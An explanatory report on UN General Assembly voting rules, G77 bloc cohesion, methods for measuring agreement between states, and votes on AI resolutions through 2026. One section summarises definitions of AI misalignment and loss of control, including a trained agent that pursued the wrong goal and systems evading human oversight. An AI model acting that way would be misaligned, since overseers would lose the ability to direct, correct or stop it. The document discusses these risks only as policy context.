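# Bloc voting in UN bodies and the prospects for catastrophic-risk provisions in global AI rules

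## How UN bodies decide on AI, and what counts as a catastrophic-risk provision

The United Nations has 193 member states, and in most of its bodies each has one vote, regardless of population. Developing countries are a large majority of members, and most of them negotiate through a coalition called the Group of 77 and China (G77). Bloc voting means that the states in such a group cast the same vote. It has shaped UN work on trade, decolonisation and climate since the 1960s, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have started to negotiate texts about AI at the UN.

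Some advocates of global AI rules worry most about catastrophic risks, above all that advanced systems might pursue aims nobody intended and that people might become unable to stop them. Rules against these risks would have to pass through UN bodies where most delegations represent countries that build few or no leading AI systems and want other things from the negotiations. Whether the rules would survive intact depends only partly on vote counts, because a large share of UN texts are adopted without a vote.

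### Majorities

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly. Its *Rules of Procedure* follow Article 18 of the UN Charter in requiring more yes votes than no votes for an ordinary decision, and a two-thirds majority for decisions on "important questions". These include recommendations on international peace and security, budgetary questions, the admission and expulsion of members, and several elections. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a state that abstains instead of voting no makes the threshold easier to reach.

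A resolution about AI and development therefore needs a simple majority. A resolution on military AI could fall under the two-thirds rule if its sponsors frame it as a recommendation on peace and security. A decision to pay for AI inspectors from the UN budget could also fall under that rule. The Assembly can add new categories to the two-thirds list by a simple majority.

If every member votes, a simple majority is 97 and two-thirds is 129. In practice, the thresholds are usually lower. A majority of members, or 97 states, must be present for a decision, and if only 97 attended and all voted, 49 could pass an ordinary resolution.

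### From draft to adopted text

One state or a few sponsors write a draft, circulate it and hold informal consultations. Most agenda items go first to one of six main committees, each of which includes all 193 members. The First Committee, for example, deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic matters. Committees decide by simple majority, even on questions that will later need a two-thirds majority. The committee then reports to the plenary, the full Assembly, which takes the final decision. The Assembly can also skip the committee stage. Resolutions on military AI have gone through the First Committee, while broader AI resolutions have gone straight to the plenary.

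Some procedural rules can decide whether a single clause survives. Any delegate may ask for a separate vote on part of a draft, and if a majority rejects that part, it is removed and the rest goes forward. So 97 states, or fewer if some abstain, could remove a paragraph on loss of control from an AI resolution and pass the rest the same day. Amendments are voted on before the draft itself, starting with the one furthest in substance from the original. A delegate can also move to adjourn the debate, and if that motion carries, the draft may never get a vote on its substance.

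In practice, most cuts to a draft happen earlier, in closed consultations. Sponsors usually want a text that nobody opposes, so they trade wording until no state asks for a vote and the text can be adopted by consensus. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 this way on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the resolution set up a yearly meeting of governments on AI that draws on the work of an independent scientific panel.

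Consensus gives a determined objector more leverage than its single vote among 193 would, even when the objector is the United States. Any representative may request a recorded vote, so a state can win concessions from sponsors who want unanimity. This is weaker than a veto, because the sponsors can let the vote happen and win it. The objector's leverage depends on how badly the sponsors want unanimity and how much the objector matters to the subject. On AI, the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, matter far more than their two votes suggest. Consensus also leaves little record of the negotiation. When negotiators trade a paragraph away in consultations, there is no roll call, and the change can be seen only by comparing drafts, where they are public.

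### What an adopted text obliges anyone to do

A General Assembly resolution is, for most purposes, a recommendation. Under the Charter, the Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and subsidiary bodies, but it cannot order a government to regulate an AI company. Resolutions do, however, create panels, open treaty negotiations and supply wording that later texts repeat.

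Treaties do bind, but only the states that consent to them, normally by ratifying after a domestic procedure of their own. A majority can adopt a treaty text over the objections of the states it most concerns and never bind them. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have the same hole in it. Votes are enough to write a rule; making it reach the laboratories is a separate problem. (Specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecommunications, have procedures and treaties of their own.)

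### The Group of 77 and China

The Group of 77 (G77) is named after the 77 developing countries that signed a joint declaration in Geneva on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. It now gives its membership as 134 countries. The *List of Negotiating Groups*, published by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), has 135 names under the G77. Two of these have no vote in the General Assembly: the Cook Islands, which is not a UN member and attends only the group's climate meetings, and the State of Palestine, which is a UN observer. That leaves the group with 133 votes, or 132 without China, while countries outside the group have 60.

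| If all 193 members vote | Simple majority | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes needed | 97 | 129 |
| Votes a united G77 and China could spare | 36 | 4 |
| No votes needed to defeat a text | 97 | 65 |
| No votes available outside the G77 | 60 | 60 |

A fully united G77 could therefore pass any text, including one that needs a two-thirds majority, but that text would fail if just five members voted no. Abstentions would matter less. If thirteen members abstained, the remaining 120 would still have exactly two-thirds against 60 noes.

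Western support alone is also not enough to get a catastrophic-risk provision through a contested vote of the whole Assembly. Suppose the United States and its allies proposed a clause on loss of control, and every state outside the G77 backed it, including Russia. If every member state voted, the clause would still need 37 votes from inside the G77.

The members of the Group of 77 don't agree automatically, because they have little in common beyond their position in the world economy. They include Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich and have AI ambitions of their own, and 43 of the 44 least developed countries on the UNFCCC's list. The group stays united mostly through the way it works. Its chair, held by Uruguay in 2026, rotates each year between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and speaks for all members. In each committee, members'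 diplomats agree on a position by consensus, then leave the chair, or a delegate acting for it, to negotiate. Much of this negotiation is about wording. In talks on one UN declaration, the group asked the drafters to separate the language on multilateral cooperation from the language on peace and development, and to add an explicit reference to the UN Charter. Some of its demands are blunter. In October 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the group, demanded an immediate and unconditional end to the blockade of Cuba, as reported in la diaria's *En representación del G77, Uruguay exigió “el levantamiento inmediato, completo e incondicional* (2026).

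The foreign ministers of the Group of 77 (G77) set its broad position once a year, and a summit of leaders, which last met in Kampala in January 2024, ranks above them. In the group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), adopted on 25 September, the ministers spoke of its "joint negotiating capacity" and reaffirmed national sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs. Positions that every member has to accept will tend towards such themes. Where members disagree, the group may have no position, and members are not obliged to follow one in a vote. Li and Danish (2024), in *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China*, credit the group with effectively defending its members' collective interests at the UN. Their assessment is a friendly one, as they write for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries. The group's stated business is economic. On disarmament,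 including military AI, the Non-Aligned Movement, whose membership largely overlaps with the G77's, usually speaks instead.

China's place in the Group of 77 is ambiguous, which seems to suit both sides. The group counts China in its total and describes itself on its background page as "133 countries Member States plus China". China supports the group politically and financially but does not consider itself a member, so joint statements go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". A foreign ministry spokesperson called China the group's "closest cooperation partner" in Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024). In January 2026, another spokesperson said that China stands firmly with the G77 "as the largest developing country" (Xinhua, 2026). China's status hardly matters for vote counting, since the group clears both thresholds with or without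 it. It matters more in negotiation, where China can shape the group's common position while remaining free to bargain separately as one of the two leading AI powers.

### Other blocs

The African Group has 54 members, all of which also belong to the G77. Without them, the G77 would have 79 votes, too few to pass an ordinary resolution on its own if every member of the Assembly voted. African governments therefore have more influence within the G77 than its use of a single spokesman suggests.

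The European Union's 27 members coordinate more closely than any other group. The EU has no vote, but it often speaks for its members, as European Council President António Costa did in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 (Reilly 2026, *UNGA speakers call for upholding UN-centered multilateralism*). The United States and its allies outside the EU have no equivalent organisation across all UN business. Eleven states, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, coordinate in climate talks as the Umbrella Group. The EU and the Umbrella Group together have 38 members, 27 short of the number that could defeat a text needing a two-thirds majority.

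Russia belongs to none of these groups. Its main political grouping with developing countries is BRICS, which began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, soon added South Africa, and has since admitted others. In the New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 (Xinhua, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）*, 2026), the BRICS leaders reaffirmed that they work by consensus and promised to keep voicing the concerns and priorities of the Global South. BRICS has too few members to carry a vote in the Assembly, but large G77 members can use it to agree on a position with Russia before a negotiation starts.

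### Misalignment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contains the closest thing to internationally shared definitions of the dangers at issue. Over 100 experts contributed to it. Its advisory panel included nominees from twelve G77 countries, among them China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, though the published list shows none from the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, so a nomination does not commit a government to the report's content.

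The report's glossary defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to act in ways that "conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". It can arise because developers shape a system's behaviour through training and cannot fully predict what the system will learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of the coin, and the two behaviours had looked the same during training.

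The report leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower sense, developers and users only, works better for reading UN texts, because under the broader one any request that AI respect local languages and cultures would count as a clause against misalignment.

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop such systems. This would require a system with the abilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Misalignment is the most discussed source of that propensity, but it doesn't always lead to it, and it isn't the only source. The coin-collecting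 agent was misaligned but harmless, and a person could deliberately instruct a system to evade oversight. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Five steps

A catastrophic-risk provision is a clause that deals with very large-scale dangers from AI, here chiefly misalignment and loss of control. A general wish for "safe" or "trustworthy" AI does not qualify, because it does not specify the danger. Qualifying clauses vary greatly in what they call for, so this report sorts them on a five-step scale, illustrated with invented examples.

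1. The text names the danger. It notes that people could lose control of advanced AI systems.
2. The text orders an assessment. It asks a scientific panel to report every year on how likely that is.
3. The text sets common standards or thresholds. Developers are to run agreed tests on any system above a certain level of capability.
4. The text forbids certain conduct. No state may allow the release of a system that fails those tests.
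5. The text provides for verification. Inspectors may enter data centres and examine the test records.

A clause that only names a danger can go in the preamble, which gives a resolution's reasons. Clauses from the second step up ask somebody to do something, so they must go in an operative paragraph. Higher steps also demand more, and from different states. Assessment needs a modest budget. Inspection would fall first on the United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are, and would also test the G77's commitment to non-interference, which its ministers reaffirmed in September. The scale ranks provisions by content, not legal force, so a ban ranks high even in a resolution that only recommends it, and a request for a study ranks low even in a binding treaty.

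A provision survives if it stays in the adopted text at the step its sponsors proposed. If they propose a ban and the Assembly adopts a study, the provision has fallen from the fourth step to the second and has not survived, even though the study may prove useful. Sponsors who expect resistance often weaken a clause before they show it to anyone, and a clause that starts at the first step fails this test only if it is removed from the text. A high survival rate could therefore mean that other states accept strong provisions, or that nobody has proposed one.

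## How agreement between states is measured from voting records

Recorded votes are the largest body of evidence on which governments side with which at the UN. The *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset*, by Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby, covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023 and includes 1.2 million votes by individual countries. To judge from such a record whether the G77 would stay united on a loss-of-control clause, a researcher has to reduce it to a few numbers. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different results, so the same ten votes can make two states look closely aligned on one measure and unrelated on another.

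### Comparing two states

The simplest measure is the share of identical votes, which is the number of resolutions on which two states voted the same way divided by the number on which both voted. Suppose states A and B both vote on ten resolutions. Each votes no on one resolution, but not the same one, and yes on the other nine. They differ on two resolutions and agree on eight, so their share is 80%.

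This share counts a yes against an abstention as just as much of a disagreement as a yes against a no. Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed a finer measure in 1999, the S-score. A no counts as 1, an abstention as 2 and a yes as 3, and the score depends on how far apart the two states' votes are:

S = 1 − 2 × Σ|x − y| / (N × d)

Here x and y are the two states' votes on a text, N is the number of texts, and d is the largest possible distance on one text, which is 2. The score S runs from −1 (opposite votes every time) to 1 (identical votes every time). A and B are two steps apart on two texts, so the distances add up to 4 and S is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. If each had abstained on the one text where it alone voted no, S would be 0.8.

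Either way, A and B look friendly. But 80% agreement means little in an assembly where most states vote yes most of the time. If A and B each voted at random, with a 90% chance of yes, both would vote yes on 81% of texts and both would vote no on 1%. They would agree 82% of the time by luck, slightly more than they actually did. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, proposed measures that correct for this. They all have the same form:

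Agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For A and B that is 1 − 0.20/0.18, or about −0.11. Zero means the states agree no more than they would by chance, and a negative score means they agree less. A and B's 80% agreement is therefore not evidence of shared preferences, but with only ten votes, −0.11 is too close to zero to show that they are opponents.

This version of the correction is Cohen's kappa, which uses each state's own rate of yes votes. Scott's pi, the other version Häge examined, uses the average of the two states' rates. The two give the same result for A and B, but they differ when one state casts many more no votes than the other. In one of Häge's examples, two states disagree 40% of the time, and one says yes to 70% of the options while the other says yes to 30%. Kappa is 0.31 and pi is 0.20, because kappa corrects for the gap in yes rates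 as a difference of habit and pi does not. Häge thinks pi suits UN votes better. Voting no takes a delegate no more effort than voting yes, so a state that casts more no votes probably does so because it objects.

S also has an implicit correction for chance. Häge showed that it amounts to assuming that states vote yes half the time, no the other half, and never abstain, which is very unlike voting in the Assembly. He used data on military alliances to show how a poor baseline can distort results. Measured by S, Britain looked closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War, whereas its kappa and pi scores with China and the Soviet Union were mostly negative.

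### Ideal points

All these scores depend on what happens to come up. If the Assembly votes five times on a war one year and once the next, two states that disagree about the war will seem to have grown closer, though neither has moved. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, built a model to deal with this problem. It gives each state a position on a single scale, its ideal point, and treats each vote as a noisy sign of that position. In a standard notation for such models:

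z = β × θ + e

θ is the state's ideal point in a given year, β describes how sharply the text divides the two ends of the scale, and e is random noise. The state votes yes if z is above an upper cut-off, no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. Each text has its own β and its own cut-offs. Take an invented text with a β of 1, cut-offs at −0.5 and 0.5, and noise that follows a standard normal curve. A state at 1 on the scale would vote yes with a probability of 69%, abstain with 24% and vote no with 7%. For a state at −1, the chances of yes and no would be reversed. Researchers run this reasoning backwards: they have the votes, and a computer looks for the positions, slopes and cut-offs that best account for them.

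Repeated resolutions make one session comparable with the next. The Assembly votes on many nearly identical texts each year, and the model keeps β and the cut-offs of such a text fixed. So if a state voted yes on it in 2010 and abstained in 2020, the model attributes the change to the state or to noise. With enough of these bridging texts, the yearly scales line up, and votes on new subjects are less likely to be mistaken for changes in states' positions.

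A simple count of yes votes cannot separate a change in states' views from a change in the text they are voting on. According to *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026), a study of the diplomacy around the war in Ukraine by the Dutch institute Clingendael, 141 states voted for pro-Ukrainian resolutions immediately after Russia's invasion in 2022, and only 79 did in December 2025. The 2022 text condemned the invasion, while the voting list in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026) shows that the text with 79 votes dealt with human rights in occupied territory. Support may well have fallen, but some of the 62-vote drop may reflect the change of text.

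The model relies on strong assumptions to make its estimates comparable. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that it requires conflict to have one dimension, the scale to stay the same from year to year, and repeated texts to keep their political meaning as well as their wording. A resolution on Gaza, for example, may mean something different after a war even if its wording is the same. Häge and Hug point to research on the US Congress in which similar assumptions almost never held.

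Erik Voeten maintains a dataset of these ideal points, and its July 2025 release covers 1946 to 2024. It now gives positions by calendar year because sessions increasingly run into the following year. One version uses only final votes on whole resolutions, and another adds votes on paragraphs, motions and amendments. The two versions correlate at 0.98, so the choice hardly matters for measuring a state's general alignment. It could matter a great deal for a single clause, and the fate of a provision on loss of control would be decided at that level.

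### How united is a bloc?

For a whole bloc, the question is how far its members' votes fall into one pile. Simon Hix and colleagues devised an agreement index for party groups in the European Parliament that works equally well for states:

Index = (M − ½ × (T − M)) / T

A bloc's agreement on a vote can be scored by taking the largest of its three counts (yes, no and abstain), subtracting half the sum of the other two, and dividing by the number of members voting. A bloc with 60 yes votes, 10 no votes and 30 abstentions scores (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40. Unanimity scores 1, and an even three-way split scores 0.

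Draguljić and Anspach (2025), in *Southern Solidarity*, used a different index in their study of the G77:

Cohesion = |P − 0.5| × 2 × 100

P is the share of members voting yes, with abstentions counted as no votes. The same bloc now scores 20 out of 100. If abstentions are left out, as Draguljić and Anspach also did in a check, 60 of 70 votes are yes and the score rises to 71. So one roll call can yield 20, 40 or 71 on a hundred-point scale. Draguljić and Anspach count abstentions as opposition because states commonly abstain on texts they dislike, to keep up an appearance of solidarity. That seems right for the G77, but the formula ignores any split between no votes and abstentions, so a bloc divided evenly between them would score 100.

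### North and South

Since the 1960s, researchers have found two main divisions in the Assembly, between East and West and between North and South. *The endurance of the G77 in international relations* (Lees 2023) reviews that research and describes the North–South split as emerging clearly in the 1970s and dominating after the Cold War. Bailey and colleagues interpret their single scale as closeness to the US-led liberal order, and most G77 states are towards the end furthest from that order. Bailey and Voeten later added a second dimension, which had no stable meaning from year to year, though it sometimes reflected positions on nuclear disarmament.

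Recent votes show the pattern clearly. In mid-December 2025 the Assembly adopted 55 resolutions from its Third Committee, which handles human rights and social affairs. On the Swiss list, 41 went to a vote, and six drew more than 50 votes against. A text against unilateral sanctions passed by 122 to 56, one on human rights and cultural diversity by 122 to 55, and one on seats in human rights treaty bodies by 124 to 53. The two sides in these votes were about as large as the G77 and the rest of the UN membership.

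A state's ideal point could predict its vote on a clause about loss of control of AI only if AI risk became another dispute of this kind. If the United States sponsored the clause and the G77 saw it as a way for Washington to keep control of the technology, ideal points might predict the vote well. If the G77 saw a common danger, or the United States opposed the clause, there would be little reason to expect states to divide as they usually do.

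### The G77's record

Draguljić and Anspach found that the G77's cohesion was relatively high in votes from 1965 to 2022, although its members have "few shared interests", according to The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024). Cohesion was lowest in the 1960s, rose until the 1980s and has stayed about level since, even as members' incomes diverged. The spread of members' ideal points shows much the same pattern. Using another researcher's data for 1999 to 2010, Lees reports that G77 states voted with each other more than 75% of the time and were more coherent than the African Union in some sessions.

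Wheeler (2021), in *Aid, Arms or Autocrats*, concludes the opposite, that G77 members "consistently fail to coordinate their voting positions". Lees replies that Wheeler asserts this without establishing it, and that his own data show the group voting differently from other states. Part of the dispute is about how to measure agreement, because G77 members can be spread out along the scale and still nearly all be at a distance from the United States. Lees seems to have the better case that the group is a voting bloc, but Wheeler's point about the spread within it is a reason not to count on 133 identical votes.

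Draguljić and Anspach analysed some 352,000 individual votes to find what predicts whether a G77 member votes with the group's majority. A state one standard deviation above the group's average income per head had about 12% higher odds of doing so. Brazil, South Africa, India and China had about half the odds of other members. These four didn't differ reliably from the rest on economic development, but their odds were about a tenth of other members' on nuclear weapons and about a sixth on arms control. Draguljić and Anspach suggest that China and India were protecting their status as nuclear powers. The model leaves most of the variation in votes unexplained, so it can't reliably predict how a member will vote on a given resolution. Still, the group's biggest members seem to break with it on dangerous technologies they own, and China owns a good deal of AI technology.

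Members of the European Union are usually the benchmark for unity. By the late 2000s they voted identically on about 70 to 80% of Assembly resolutions. This figure is probably not comparable with the G77's 75%, since a bloc of 130 states could hardly be unanimous on three-quarters of resolutions. *EU cohesion at UN* (Ragger, 2021), which covers votes from 2004 to 2020, found that EU unity on disarmament declined over the last six years because members outside NATO left the majority. Hungary also stood apart when the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security grouping that includes China and Russia. Denmark explained the vote on behalf of only the other 26 members, according to the EEAS's *EU Explanation of Vote* (2025).

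### Distance from Washington and Beijing

The distance between two states on the ideal-point scale is the gap between their positions. Since the scale measures closeness to the US-led order, it measures distance from the United States better than distance from China. A G77 member can appear close to China merely because both are far from the United States.

A country's agreement score can also change because the reference state votes differently. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported that the United States voted with Russia against a European-backed text on the invasion of Ukraine, so every government that backed Ukraine as before agreed less with the United States on that vote. *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (News Arena, 2026) cites a Japanese newspaper's count that the United States opposed 90% of the resolutions that passed by vote that year. A country that voted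 yes on all of them would have agreed with the United States at most 10% of the time, even if it had not changed any of its own positions.

Many of those votes were lopsided. Of the 41 Third Committee resolutions that went to a vote in December 2025, 29 drew four no votes or fewer. In March 2026 the Assembly voted 150 to 1 on International Coffee Day. Votes like these raise the share of identical votes between almost any two states other than the lone objector, as well as the cohesion of almost any bloc. A comparison of the G77's unity in 2020 and 2026 therefore needs to correct for agreement expected by chance. Without that correction, the effect of American no votes would look like greater solidarity among G77 members.

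How closely the G77 votes with China depends on the subject, which an average over all subjects hides. Disarmament is the clearest example. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a Japanese-led text on a roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons by 147 votes to 5, with China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua voting against. Since only 60 states are outside the G77, at least 87 of the yes votes came from inside it. On the same day, the Assembly voted 123 to 52 for a text on weapons in space that promotes a draft treaty by China and Russia.

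### Texts without votes

Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022) explain in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly* that the UN publishes at most the vote totals unless a state requests a recorded vote. Häge and Hug found that the share of decisions made by roll call ranged from about 10% to almost 50% between 1945 and 2011. Decisions made without a roll call can also be important. Since 1988 the US State Department has named important consensus decisions as well as important votes in its yearly report on UN voting, and for long stretches it named more consensus decisions than votes.

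Leaving out consensus decisions distorts the scores. Häge and Hug illustrate this with invented votes by the United States and the Soviet Union. Each power takes the same positions on ten texts in both of two years, so their weighted disagreement is 0.40 each year when every text is counted. Two of the texts are adopted by consensus in the first year and four in the second. Excluding these raises the figure to 0.50 in the first year and 0.67 in the second, even though only the behaviour of other states has changed.

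Häge and Hug's remedy is to count each consensus decision as a yes from every member. Applied to states A and B, with 30 consensus texts added to their ten votes, it gives these results:

| Measure | Ten recorded votes | With 30 consensus texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identical votes | 80% | 95% |
| S-score | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Counting resolutions adopted without a vote as agreement sharply raises the S-score and the share of decisions on which two states agree, but barely changes kappa. Häge and Hug defend counting them because a state that lets a text pass is on record as accepting it. That is fair for the final text, but not for any paragraph the state had cut from the draft.

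The First Committee's 2025 session was an exception to the usual practice of adopting texts by consensus. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 49 of the committee's 63 texts went to a recorded vote. Delegations asked for 160 votes, many on single paragraphs. A request from one state can be enough to bring a text to a vote. Reaching Critical Will, which tracks disarmament diplomacy, lists the United States as the only state to ask for a vote on a text against an arms race in space, which then passed the Assembly by 177 to 2. Eleven states, including all nine that have nuclear weapons, asked for votes on the nuclear roadmap text or its paragraphs.

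Military subjects therefore have a fuller voting record than others. In Draguljić and Anspach's data, votes on economic development, the G77's main business, make up only about 11% of the total, compared with about 20% for the Palestinian conflict and 21% for arms control. The headline figure for the group's cohesion largely reflects votes on Palestine and weapons. Texts on military uses of AI have gone to a vote, but resolution 79/325, which set up the yearly dialogue on AI, has no roll-call record.

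### Who writes the agenda

Sponsors decide what the Assembly votes on, and they rarely bring a text they expect to lose. In November 2025 Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, brought the Second Committee a text against economic coercion of developing countries, which passed by 123 to 15 with 39 abstentions, according to a United Nations record. The group agrees easily on texts of this kind. Subjects that divide it tend not to reach a vote, so they are missing from the voting records.

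Draguljić and Anspach call this survival bias, and they interviewed three diplomats from a delegation that had recently chaired the group to learn what the votes leave out. All three were pessimistic. They described common positions as weak and watered down, and one called consensus among 134 countries with different interests "suicide". Three people from one delegation are a small sample, and chairs see the worst of the quarrels. Even so, the group can bargain hard and still vote together, and it would settle its position on a risk clause during that bargaining.

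Failed drafts and deleted paragraphs are also hard to trace. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025), the UN's own file, covers only adopted resolutions. Fjelstul and colleagues found that the older Voeten data, which many studies use, included no votes on amendments for 27 sessions since 1974. Their database fills many of these gaps, but its 2022 version left out votes in the main committees, including about 60 in which a draft failed for good.

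### Absence and influence

Some states don't vote on a given resolution. On the 2025 text about human rights in occupied Ukraine, 79 states voted yes, 16 voted no, 73 abstained and 25 did not vote. A delegate may have been in another meeting, had no instructions, or stayed away to avoid offending either side. A state that falls too far behind on its UN dues can also lose its vote. Some delegations later tell the secretariat how they meant to vote, but the official tally doesn't change. Häge and Hug calculate that about 89% of agreement scores for pairs of states are based on fewer resolutions than the Assembly adopted that year, because one or both states were absent for some of them. Small missions miss the most meetings, so the record is probably least reliable for the poorest members of the G77.

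A matching vote also doesn't show who persuaded whom. Draguljić and Anspach's interviewees thought that richer members vote with the G77 so often because they write much of its agenda, and one said Singapore had "a disproportionate influence". Other delegates have told researchers that they back positions in which their country has no interest because they expect the favour to be returned. One of Draguljić and Anspach's interviewees accused China of using the group to "piggyback on support from developing countries" in its disputes with the West. Another said that members listen very carefully when China speaks because of its bilateral leverage over them.

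If China and 120 developing countries voted together to delete a paragraph on loss of control, every measure here would show near-perfect agreement. The roll call would look the same whether China led the others, China joined an existing majority, or many of the 120 had no view on the paragraph and voted with the group out of solidarity. Anyone trying to save the paragraph would need a different diplomatic approach in each case.

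## How states have voted on AI in the General Assembly

AI was a marginal subject at the UN until recently. The Assembly's president said at the close of the general debate in September 2026 that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But the Assembly and its committees have acted on only a little more than a dozen texts about AI since 2023, and some of those passed without a vote.

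The table lists the main ones. Counts run yes–no–abstain and come from the plenary unless the date column says otherwise.

| Date | Sponsor | Subject | Result | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Austria | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Mar 2024 | United States | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | No vote | |
| Jul 2024 | China | Capacity-building | No vote | |
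| Nov 2024 (committee) | Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI | 165–2–6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Dec 2024 | Austria | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Aug 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica, as facilitators | Scientific panel and yearly dialogue | No vote | |
| Dec 2025 | Austria | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | United States, Russia, Israel and three others |
| Dec 2025 | Netherlands, South Korea | Military AI (80/58) | 167–5–5 | United States, Russia, Israel and two others |
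| Dec 2025 | Mexico and others | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | United States, Russia, France, United Kingdom and five others |
| Feb 2026 | Secretary-General's list | Appointing the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | United States, Paraguay |
| Aug 2026 | Tajikistan | International day of AI | Adopted, count not reported | |
| Autumn 2026 (committee) | Austria | Autonomous weapons | 163 in favour | |
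| Nov 2026 (committee) | Russia | AI governance | 79–57–47 | United States, Japan, Paraguay and others |

Until 2026, states voted on military AI resolutions but adopted the main civilian ones without a vote. The United States led the first civilian resolution in March 2024, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that China's resolution on poorer countries' access to AI followed that summer with American support.

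Resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue on AI, was also adopted without a vote, in August 2025. The United States did not force a vote on it, even though at the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Within six months, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members.

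### Weapons

Autonomous weapons are systems that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. Austria's first resolution on them passed by 152 votes to 4, according to *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone Toward New International Law* (2024) by SGI, a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports a vote of 166 to 3 a year later. The latest figure, 163 in favour, comes from the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It matches no earlier vote and appears to be the First Committee's result from autumn 2026.

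Support has barely moved in three years, but the countries in opposition have changed. India voted no in 2023, but in December 2025 it neither voted no nor abstained. The United States joined the noes that month, and China abstained.

The American change of position is clearest on military AI, because the Netherlands and South Korea introduced similar resolutions in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the United States voted yes, and only North Korea and Russia voted no. The 2025 resolution set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States voted against it, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

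Few states followed the United States. The United Nations listed eight states that voted no or abstained on the 2024 text in committee, and its summary of the 2025 plenary vote lists ten. Argentina, Burundi, Israel and the United States appear only on the second list, and Ethiopia and Syria only on the first.

Mexico and other states proposed the text on nuclear command in 2025, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports. They worried that a technical fault in an AI system could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The first operative paragraph demands that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) prints this paragraph with the committee's document number but gives the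 plenary vote, which was 118–9–44. The committee vote was 115–8–44, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

Of the texts in the table, this resolution has the clause most like a catastrophic-risk provision. The clause is fairly strong, around the fourth step of the five-step scale, because demanding that people stay in control in effect forbids giving control to AI. However, the resolution is only a recommendation. It passed even though six of the nine nuclear-armed states, which would have to comply, voted no (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no.

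Nuclear texts usually divide states by alliance, whatever else they contain, so the 44 abstentions should not all be read as doubts about controlling AI. The same Assembly passed a text on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, which had nothing to do with AI, by 135 to 11 with 33 abstentions.

### The scientific panel, February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the Assembly to vote on appointing the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed two inspectors, one of them an American, to a UN oversight body, and no state had asked for a vote.

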